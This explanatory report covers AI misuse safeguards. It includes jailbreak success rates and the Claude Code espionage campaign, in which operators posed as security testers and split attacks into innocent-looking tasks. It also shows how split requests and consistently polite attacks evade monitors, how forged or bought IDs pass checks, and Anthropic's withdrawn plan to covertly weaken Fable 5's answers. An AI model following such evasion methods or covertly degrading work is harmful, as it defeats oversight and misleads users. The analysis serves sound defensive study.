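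Anthropic also built an automated attacker, a Claude model that tried to make other models complete short hacking tasks. It could take up to 400 turns, break a task into pieces and start again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

Human experts did better against Fable 5 than ready-made methods did. One outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The partner's test therefore shows how Fable 5 handles publicly known jailbreaks and doesn't measure how often skilled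 people would get past its safeguards.

Across the 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 gave some help with the requested harm in about 3% of its answers to harmful requests through the API and about 1.5% in the app.

All these figures come from tests in which the researchers knew which requests were harmful. In real traffic, Anthropic can only estimate how many harmful requests it misses.

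The consequences of missing a harmful purpose also vary widely. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. All four criteria concern what a user could do, regardless of intent.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that biology safeguards on earlier models did little to stop people without training from working on dual-use problems, and that access to the models often raised their performance to expert level or above. These findings, from February, before Fable 5, help explain why Anthropic began with such a broad block.

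### Limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic tells users when Fable 5's classifiers pass a request to another model, but it originally planned to give no notice when it limited Fable 5's answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the software that trains large models or designing the chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original system card's passage on these limits. The passage lists several methods, including rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations, and states that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

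*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those requests could still be a large share of one profession's traffic. For example, if people who build large models sent 0.3% of Fable 5's requests, and all the affected requests were theirs, one in ten of their requests would get a worse answer.

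Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models is a rule about purpose, but the safeguards limited access by topic, based on certain kinds of engineering. A university group that studies how to train models safely needs much of the same engineering as a commercial rival. Lambert, who is in the same position because he works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling".

Anthropic enforced the rule through safeguards because it reasoned that terms alone would not stop the people most willing to break them. Keeping the safeguards secret could make them more effective, since a rival can tell from a visible block which requests to reword. *LLM Novice Uplift* offers some support from biology, where outright refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong or misleading answers.

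Secrecy harms people whom the classifier flags by mistake. An engineer who gets poor code from Fable 5 may blame the model or spend a week looking for the fault in their own work. They also can't appeal. The altered answers that US agencies later recommended for suspected distillers have the same flaw. Academics who test models would also have unknowingly published scores for a deliberately weakened version.

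The backlash began within hours and included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that safety talk serves to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's.

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic removed the hidden limits. Requests about frontier development would now go openly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and hacking. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust.

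### False pretexts and split tasks

People rarely seek help with a harmful project in a single request. Brown and colleagues report that the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He did not directly ask how to build a bomb, and a novelist might ask the same three questions.

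In the best-documented case of users hiding their purpose, a group used Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

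Real security testers also identify themselves as testers and ask for the same tasks, so Claude could not tell from the words alone that the operators' claim was false. The operators were eventually caught because the activity was so sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. The choice of targets could also have been a clue, since few genuine testers would have permission to test technology companies, banks and government agencies in several countries at once.

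To measure how much splitting helps, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 difficult biology questions that Claude models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly. When a weak model divided each question into harmless-looking parts, GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts. The weak model then combined those answers and got 45–51% of the original questions right, though some of these were lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% right when asked directly and about 80% through splitting. Splitting helped less with Gemini because it refused fewer questions to begin with.

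Judging the parts one at a time works poorly. Brown and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, Meta's free safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76.

### Monitors that read a whole conversation

Reading the whole conversation should make it easier to detect a harmful task that a user has split into smaller requests, because the pieces appear together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of misuse monitors on simulated conversations between users and AI agents, with each monitor set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the split tasks, and versions that saw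 everything up to that point caught 94–96%.

The monitors were much worse at recognising when a conversation turned harmful. In one example, the agent drafts a fake email at message 14, sends it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm is useful between messages 25 and 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data was sent. The best monitor raised its first alarm during the useful period in only half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at steps that were only preparation.

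Most monitors also flagged 28–48% of the conversations that ended with the agent refusing the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm occurred. The alarms are useless to a provider deciding whether to stop the agent, but they can help one that wants to know what the user intends. A refused request for help with stealing passwords is some of the best evidence of intent a provider will get.

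One language model wrote all the conversations, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores are not evidence of resistance to a deliberate adversary. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) suggests that monitors can do much worse against one. When attacks stayed polite throughout, a monitor that adds up suspicion turn by turn caught 12% of harmful conversations and flagged 15% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

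The main model can also judge a request by what came earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's reviewers tested Mythos 5 with a simulated user who wanted a fake grassroots campaign and asked for its components one at a time, each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. This only works while the earlier requests are in the conversation, and the user could start a new conversation.

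### Monitors that follow a user

Brown and colleagues propose tracking users across conversations by keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and showing them to a language model together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because ordinary questions can't displace an early warning sign. But false alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests were a small fraction of a user's total.

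This method assumes that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. If a reseller's customers share a key, one customer's chemistry homework could be grouped with another's questions about explosives. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this with a system that groups similar transcripts from many accounts. The system compares each new transcript with compact summaries of the existing groups, because regrouping everything after each action would take too long. It links accounts by what they are working on, so it could connect an attacker's accounts even if they share no payment card or device.

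Another response is to stop guessing at intent. *Magnet* (2026) argues for tracking what a user has gradually got the system to produce, whatever reason they give. The provider would add up the capability each user has gained over all their sessions and step in when the total becomes dangerous. This avoids the hardest inference, and a false pretext wouldn't change the total. However, a vaccine laboratory would build up much the same total as a weapons programme, probably faster, since it has no reason to spread out its questions. A provider could use the total to identify which users could do the most damage, but it would still have to find out who they are and why they need the help.

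## What the error rates mean across millions of users

Researchers test a detector on cases whose answers they know and report how often it is right. A provider instead sees a flag and needs to know how likely it is that the customer is hiding something. That depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare such customers are.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a provider receives *N* connections, and a share *π* of them, the base rate, come through a distant VPN. A detector flags a share *d* of the VPN connections (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the direct ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags *πdN* connections correctly and (1 − *π*)*fN* wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

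precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, applied it to intrusion detection software, which watches a computer system for signs of a break-in. He illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for every sick one. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

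CalcuLatency, which detects distant VPNs from differences in reply times, caught 89.1% of VPN connections on its testbed and wrongly flagged 0.95% of direct connections overall. The table applies those rates to 100,000 connections.

| Connections that use a distant VPN | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 855 | 91% |
| 1% | 891 | 940 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 89 | 949 | 9% |

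The number of wrong flags is nearly the same in all three rows because most connections in each are direct. At a 1% base rate, catching every VPN would raise the detector's precision only from 49% to 52%, while halving its false positives would raise it to 65%. With the 63.9% detection rate that Ramesh and colleagues measured among volunteers, precision would be 40%. At a service with 100 million connections a day and a 1% base rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 940,000 direct connections daily.

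If each direct connection had an independent 0.95% chance of a false flag, about 62% of honest users (1 − 0.9905¹⁰⁰) would be flagged at least once in 100 connections. The real errors probably fall on fewer people, mainly those whose networks discard probes. They could fail the test every day while most users never fail it. Requiring flags on several different days would clear people who had one slow connection, but not people on these networks.

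### What 210 connections can establish

The 0.95% figure comes from two errors in 210 direct connections, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag 3,366 of the 99,000 direct connections in the 1% row, and precision would be 21%. At the bottom of the plausible range, about 0.1%, precision would be close to 90%. A provider therefore can't tell from this experiment whether most flags would be right. The uncertainty is probably wider, since the connections came from only 137 different addresses and repeated tests of one address aren't fully independent.

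Excluding inconclusive measurements removes both errors, but the false-positive rate remains uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags 1.7% of direct connections would have about a 1 in 40 chance of making no errors on a sample of 210, and about 35% of its flags would be correct.

A provider that wanted 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1% could tolerate about one false positive per 10,000 direct connections. To be reasonably sure that its detector was that good, it would have to test about 30,000 direct connections without an error. A large provider has more than enough traffic for this test, but it can't be certain which of its connections are direct.

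### From a VPN to a barred region

The regional rule depends on where a VPN user is, which adds a second step to the calculation. If *r* is the share of correctly flagged VPN users who are in a barred region, then

probability that a flagged user is in a barred region = precision × *r*.

Suppose *r* is 20%. Then 178 of the 891 VPN connections in the 1% row come from barred regions. The provider has flagged 1,831 connections in all, so less than 10% of the flagged connections come from barred regions. The others come from 713 people who use a VPN in a permitted country and 940 who don't use a distant VPN at all.

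A better VPN detector could remove the 940 but not the 713, so even a perfect one would be right about the region only 20% of the time. To do better, the provider has to combine the flag with other evidence.

### Adding signals together

Bayes' rule is easier to use with several signals if it is written in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after a flag = odds before × *d* / *f*.

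For CalcuLatency, *d* / *f* is about 94. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so a flag raises the odds to about 94 to 99, or the 49% probability in the table. If a second signal errs independently of the first, the provider can also multiply the odds by that signal's *d* / *f*.

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 customers are in barred regions. Each of three signals, such as a mismatched time zone or a foreign card, appears for 60% of the barred customers and 3% of the legitimate ones. Acting on one signal alone would catch 600 barred customers and 2,970 legitimate ones, a precision of 17%. Now suppose the provider acts only when all three appear, and the signals are independent among barred customers. It would then catch 216 barred customers (60% × 60% × 60% of 1,000). The number of legitimate customers it would catch depends on why they show the signals.

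| Why legitimate customers show the signals | Legitimate customers with all three | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated reasons | 3 | 99% |
| Travel triggers all three for 0.5% of customers; otherwise unrelated reasons | 497 | 30% |
| Travel is always the reason | 2,970 | 7% |

In the middle row, travel explains only a sixth of the false alarms on each signal, yet it cuts precision from 99% to 30%. In the bottom row, the provider requires two more signals and does worse than with a single signal, because every traveller, including the consultant from Lyon, shows them and many barred customers don't.

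Free Press Journal reported in July that Anthropic combines several signals, including the time zone of the user's computer. The time zone signal adds less to a VPN flag than it appears to, because honest VPN users often trigger both.

A more useful addition would be a signal that travel doesn't affect. The Chinese technology site Leiphone may have described one in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, an exclusive on suspensions at the Chinese operations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. It said that one Singapore account had been identified because of the previous Sunday, 20 September, a working day in China to make up for time off around the Mid-Autumn Festival. Hours of activity can't distinguish users in China from users in Singapore, but working calendars can. Anthropic has not confirmed using such a signal.

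Using the model on one make-up Sunday is weak evidence of where a person is. If 70% of office workers in China use it that day and 10% of those in Singapore do, the likelihood ratio is 7, which would raise a 1% probability that a user is in China to just under 7%. For ten colleagues who all worked that day, multiplying the ratios gives 7¹⁰, or about 280 million to one. But multiplying assumes the ten acted independently, and a product launch could bring a whole Singapore team into the office on the same Sunday. The provider would have to check whether the team worked on several make-up days and stayed away on ordinary Sundays.

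### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a customer is barred. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a barred customer alone and *W* the cost of acting against a legitimate one. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a miss, the provider should ban only when it is more than 90% sure. If the provider is only asking for further evidence, and bothering a legitimate customer is a ninth as bad as a miss, 10% is enough. The VPN flag above was right about the region just under 10% of the time, which is close to the threshold for asking and far below the threshold for a ban. A provider with a range of responses can therefore use weak evidence without harming many people, provided the first response is mild.

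The harm from a miss also varies. A student in Shanghai who gets help with an essay does Anthropic little damage, while a laboratory collecting millions of answers for distillation could do a great deal. The threshold should therefore be lower for an account with heavy, systematic use than for a student's, even if the evidence about location is identical.

A wrongful ban does more harm when the customer is a company. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes recent reports of entire organisations losing access to Claude, and suggests that appeals, administrators' controls and billing aren't always coordinated when this happens. A count of suspended accounts may record a company and a hobbyist in much the same way.

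The customer suffers most of the harm from a wrongful ban, while the provider pays any sanctions fine for a miss, so a provider that considers only its own interests will tend to ban too readily. The prospect of lost sales, however, discourages bans. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

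Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a detector or switch it off, according to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin. The slides also say that it is easy to build a detector that catches every attack or one that never accuses an innocent user, since the first can flag everyone and the second can flag nobody.

### Why misses are hard to count

There is no record of undetected evaders, who have good reason not to identify themselves. Published detection rates come from tests like CalcuLatency's, in which researchers set up the VPN connections themselves. The people a provider most wants to find choose their own set-ups to avoid detection, so these rates may not apply to them.

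Comparing two detectors is one way to estimate how many barred accounts both miss. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a device check finds 500 barred accounts, a payment check finds 400, and 200 accounts are on both lists. The payment check found 40% of the accounts the device check found (200 of 500). If it also found 40% of all barred accounts, there are 1,000 in total. The two checks together found 700, so they missed 300.

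The estimate is too low if the same people evade both checks. Another 2,000 evaders who never share a device or a card wouldn't change any of the three counts, so the estimate would still be 1,000. As with the traveller's signals, a common cause distorts the calculation, this time by making the provider look more successful than it is.

A random audit would avoid this. In the 1% row of the CalcuLatency example, the detector misses 109 VPN connections among the 98,169 it doesn't flag. If a provider could examine 10,000 unflagged connections closely enough to tell which used VPNs, it would expect to find about 11. It would have to bother nearly 10,000 innocent people to find them, and some evaders would abandon their accounts rather than answer.

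Anthropic estimated in its stock-market filing that customers whose use broke its rules provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, puts Anthropic's revenue for that period at about $33 billion, which makes the rule-breakers' share $1.65–2.31 billion. 袁 says that Anthropic identified the violations only later. The estimate covers violations of all Anthropic's rules, including those unrelated to location. If it counts only customers whom Anthropic eventually caught, the true share is higher. 袁 assumes that Chinese users paid a considerable part of the total, which is plausible, but the filing doesn't break the estimate down by country.

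### The suspensions of autumn 2026

At the start of October, users in Hong Kong and Russia reported suddenly losing their Claude accounts, according to *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), which drew partly on the South China Morning Post. One Hong Kong user had reached Claude through the commercial service NordVPN for about six months when Anthropic's security team cancelled the account by email, citing "suspicious signals". In Russia, Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the internet company Yandex, also found Claude unavailable.

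Anthropic doesn't support Hong Kong or Russia, so if these users were where they appeared to be, Anthropic correctly enforced its rules by closing their accounts. Jin made the same point, noting that Anthropic had announced no new policy on VPNs and might be applying its existing regional rules more strictly. Jin's headline attributes the bans to VPN use, which goes further than the evidence. RB.RU's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* (2026) reported that some suspended accounts had both foreign IP addresses and foreign payment methods. Those accounts would have passed a simple check of IP address against payment method, so Anthropic probably relied on some other signal.

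If Anthropic had begun banning people for VPN use alone, customers in permitted countries should have lost accounts too, since many of them use VPNs. The reports from Hong Kong and Russia don't describe such cases, but journalists there were looking for local ones, so we can't tell from their reports how many legitimate VPN users Anthropic suspended at the same time.

The Hong Kong case is also evidence about misses, because Anthropic took about six months to act on the account. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who lasted more than a year. He wrote only in English at first to avoid attention, then relaxed and began using Chinese. Anthropic eventually closed his account, saying its system had classified him as under 18. He said he could have accepted being banned for being Chinese.

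That ban was a false positive under the age rule if the user was the adult he said he was. But he was ineligible under the regional rule all along, so Anthropic reached the right outcome by accident. A test of the age classifier should count him as an error, but he shouldn't be counted among customers who unfairly lost access.

Other cases look more like real errors. In *None-US Claude users*, the Hacker News user Amir6, who gave his local time as Eastern, described waking on 17 June to three emails from Anthropic, which had suspended his account under the supported-country policy, again because of "suspicious signals", and refunded his subscription and credits. He had been a customer for more than two years, usually on the most expensive plans. If he was in Toronto or New York, the regional rule gave no reason to suspend him. But his story is self-reported, and neither Anthropic's evidence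 nor his location is public. The post's title links the suspension to his use of Fable 5, which Anthropic had disabled for everyone five days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

On 10 April, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, for "suspicious activity". It restored the account within hours, after he posted the notice on X. Villpress (2026) took the speed as a sign that Anthropic cares about its reputation among AI developers. The reversal suggests that the ban was a mistake, but most customers couldn't have drawn as much attention to a ban.

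### What appeals can and can't reveal

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans and appeals on its Transparency Hub. The latest totals come from the July 2026 version of the page (Anthropic, 2026), and the earlier ones from the versions of January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded | Overturned, as a share of all bans |
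|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 2026 figures spread widely in China during the October suspensions. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), on the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), took the low success rate as proof that appeals are nearly useless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one guilty one. The rate doesn't establish that, because most appeals would fail whether nearly all the bans were correct or the reviewers were careless.

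The totals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.37% of all bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the figure would be about 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably closer to 0.37%, because many of the 11.4 million are likely fake accounts that software opened in bulk, and their operators have little reason to appeal. But some legitimate customers will have moved to a competitor without appealing, and reviewers will have rejected some good appeals.

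Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic lowered its threshold and banned more legitimate customers along with the prohibited ones, that it reviewed appeals more carefully, or that more wrongly banned people learned they could appeal. Anthropic may also have changed how it counts bans. The 2025 versions of the page describe bans only for violating the Usage Policy, while the 2026 versions add the commercial and consumer terms and the regional policy.

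Some overturned bans may not have been mistakes. 袁 reports that in August 2024 a user of the Chinese forum LINUX DO posted a template for appeals to Anthropic, with advice on explaining unusual log-ins, and that some users recovered their accounts. When a reviewer restores the account of someone in mainland China, a correct ban is counted as an error and a barred customer goes undetected again. Anthropic could make the figures much more informative by publishing bans and overturned bans for each rule, and by reporting how many restored accounts it later closed again.

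## Checking documents instead of inferring

When indirect signs leave a provider unsure about a customer, it can ask the person or organisation for documents that prove their identity. This is called identity verification, and banks have long had to do it before opening an account. OpenAI began asking some organisations for identity documents in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), and Anthropic began asking some Claude users a year later.

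### How a check works

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers for verification: using certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety or compliance measures. These are broad enough to cover almost anything, so users can rarely tell why they have to verify. At launch, Anthropic said the checks would apply in a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

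When OpenAI checks documents, it is usually for access to a particular product. According to *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to verify a business, a person or both before using certain models or features. The company also occasionally asks ordinary users for a copy of their ID to confirm that they are eligible, and according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI makes no exceptions.

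At Anthropic, a person's check has four steps:

1. Persona, the outside company that also checks ages for ChatGPT, asks the user to choose the region that issued their document.
2. The user photographs the original passport, driving licence or identity card. Persona rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs.
3. The user may have to take a live selfie. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, not a picture or a recording.
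4. Anthropic decides what happens to the account.

Anthropic originally let people take the selfie with a computer's webcam but now requires a phone, probably because it is easier to feed a fake video into a computer.

Anthropic allows several attempts at verification and then offers a contact form. OpenAI's staff can't override or explain a result, but a customer who fails keeps the access they already had. On OpenAI's forum, a solo developer described passing every step and then seeing the status "Identity rejected", in *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant said they failed because software had read their document in the wrong language. The reply was that OpenAI didn't allow retries and that support staff couldn't reset the check.

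### What a document proves

Someone who passes a document check has shown that they held a genuine-looking document and resembled the photo on it. What else they have shown depends on the document.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | Name, age, nationality | Where the holder lives or is now, and who employs them |
| Residence permit | Right to live in the issuing country until a certain date | Whether the holder is there now |
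| Driving licence | Usually, that the holder lived in the issuing place when they got it | Nationality, and whether the holder has moved |
| Company registration number | That the company exists, and its legal address | Who owns it and where its staff work |

The consultant's French passport doesn't show whether she is in Lyon or Shanghai, so it can't establish whether she may use ChatGPT today. Anthropic's checks would not have been enough for the June 2026 order against foreign nationals, because they accept driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners. None of these documents shows what the holder wants to use the model for.

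OpenAI requires an ID from a country it supports. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian ID would disqualify someone wherever they lived. Under OpenAI's current wording, a Russian passport doesn't qualify, but OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so the Russian developer in Berlin could use her German one. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" and doesn't list the exceptions.

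### The complaints about Russian passports

In October 2026, Claude users reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) gathered complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One man described himself as a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it closed his account without explanation. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans.

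Anthropic has confirmed that it runs these checks and may then ban an account for breaking its rules. By the end of October it had not commented on the complaints. Its regional policy doesn't mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans.

Anthropic may treat a Russian passport as evidence that the user lives in Russia. Meduza's report of bans on people who lived elsewhere but had no residence permit there fits that explanation. The inference might be reasonable for a user whose only other sign of location is a VPN address, since most Russian citizens live in Russia. It would be a bad one for someone whose payments, working hours and conversations all point to New Zealand, where almost every holder of a Russian passport is an emigrant or a visitor.

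Another possibility is that the banned users signed up from Russia. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) shows that on both dates Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification, though Anthropic has since removed the phrase. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and then emigrated could lose it under that rule, however long they had lived abroad.

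The passport may also have been only one sign among many. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said its staff had reviewed "a large number of signals". If the letter is genuine, it suggests that Anthropic already suspected him, although the company may send the same text to everyone it bans.

The complaints come only from people who lost their accounts, so they can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing how often it bans people with Russian passports and people with other passports when the evidence about their location is similar.

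### Checking who owns a company

To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus a photo ID from the person applying. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official business documents and a description of the intended use, and may compare them with government records. Neither company asks for a list of shareholders in its published instructions. A Singapore firm with a majority owner in Hangzhou could therefore answer every listed question truthfully and pass, unless the provider looked up the owners itself.

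Finding out who owns a company can take several searches. Singapore's company records name direct shareholders, but if the main one is a holding company in Luxembourg, the provider has to search again there. Many countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Singapore's isn't public, and others have become harder to use. In 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down the general public's right to search member states' registers, in a case from Luxembourg. In March 2025, the United States stopped requiring domestic companies to report their beneficial owners.

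Even an open register might not reveal that Anthropic's rule applies. Registers usually list people who hold more than 25% of a company, while Anthropic's 50% limit applies to the combined share of all owners from unsupported regions. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a Singapore firm. Anthropic bars the firm because together they own 60%, but the register may not name any Chinese owner because none of them holds more than 25%.

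Owners can also hide their control through private contracts. A Singaporean can hold shares in her own name while a contract obliges her to vote as a Chinese company instructs. A lender or a sole customer can also control a firm without owning any of it. A provider can require customers to certify who owns and controls them. This will stop ineligible firms that answer honestly and give the provider grounds to cancel a contract if it discovers a lie, but it won't help the provider discover one.

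Qian wrote that Anthropic's ownership rule had closed the subsidiary loophole, but the reports about Ant Group and ByteDance came ten months after the rule.

### Letting an institution vouch for a purpose

Requests for dual-use work, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, rarely reveal the user's purpose. Providers have therefore set up programmes in which applicants explain their work in advance, usually with an institution's backing.

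Anthropic offers such applicants Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes, and its safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two application routes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Large business customers can also get it through Anthropic's security product. A company that does general software work can't apply, even though Mythos costs the same as Fable.

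Anthropic's approval email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one customer published, shows how narrow an approval can be. After reviewing the uses the customer described, Anthropic stopped blocking the customer's dual-use security work by default, including basic penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The approval covered one organisation account, and any others the customer's team had would each need a separate application.

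In biology, OpenAI relies more on the institution. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation, and to have a research purpose consistent with its mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, and it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can be a serious obstacle for some legitimate researchers.

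OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is more open. Since February 2026, individual security workers have been able to apply by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Freelancers do a lot of security work, so requiring an institution would exclude many of the people who find and report flaws. But an identity check shows only who a freelancer is, and nobody else has vouched for their purpose. The check may still discourage misuse, since OpenAI would know whom to report.

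An institution can vouch for a purpose because it has information that a provider can't get from a request. When a laboratory asks for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a filter detects alarming words, while the university has the grant application, the safety committee's approval and colleagues who would notice if no antivenom work were going on. A verified member of an institution can also vouch for others. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) introduced subscriptions for research groups in which a verified principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory, can add its other members. Anthropic then relies on that scientist's judgement of them.

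Vouching can fail because a person with a legitimate job can have a harmful aim. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and died before any trial. If the FBI was right, an applicant like the sender would have met all of OpenAI's published requirements, with a real identity, a real affiliation and a purpose that fitted his institution's mission. A provider therefore still has to watch what approved users do, even though most of their requests will look alarming.

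### Forged papers and borrowed faces

Qian reports that AI tools have produced fake IDs good enough to pass verification on major platforms, and that deepfakes have passed remote face checks. In 2024, the news site 404 Media paid $15 for a generated image of a fake ID and used one from the same service to get through the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

People can pass a document check with somebody else's genuine papers, which better forgery detection wouldn't prevent. According to Qian, recruiters travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will complete an identity check for money. The passport is real and the face matches, but someone else then uses the account. Qian cites the precedent of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human. Dealers collected scans in Cambodia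 and Kenya and sold them for under $30. Buyers can later use the same faces and papers to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people who sold them to face the legal consequences.

OpenAI makes this more expensive by letting each person verify only one account or organisation. At $30 per person, verified identities for the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost about $720,000, and each ban would have added to the cost. That might ruin a small reseller, but an AI laboratory could afford it. The iris price is only a rough guide, and the operators would need identities only for the accounts that had to verify. Qian says she could still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering a check.

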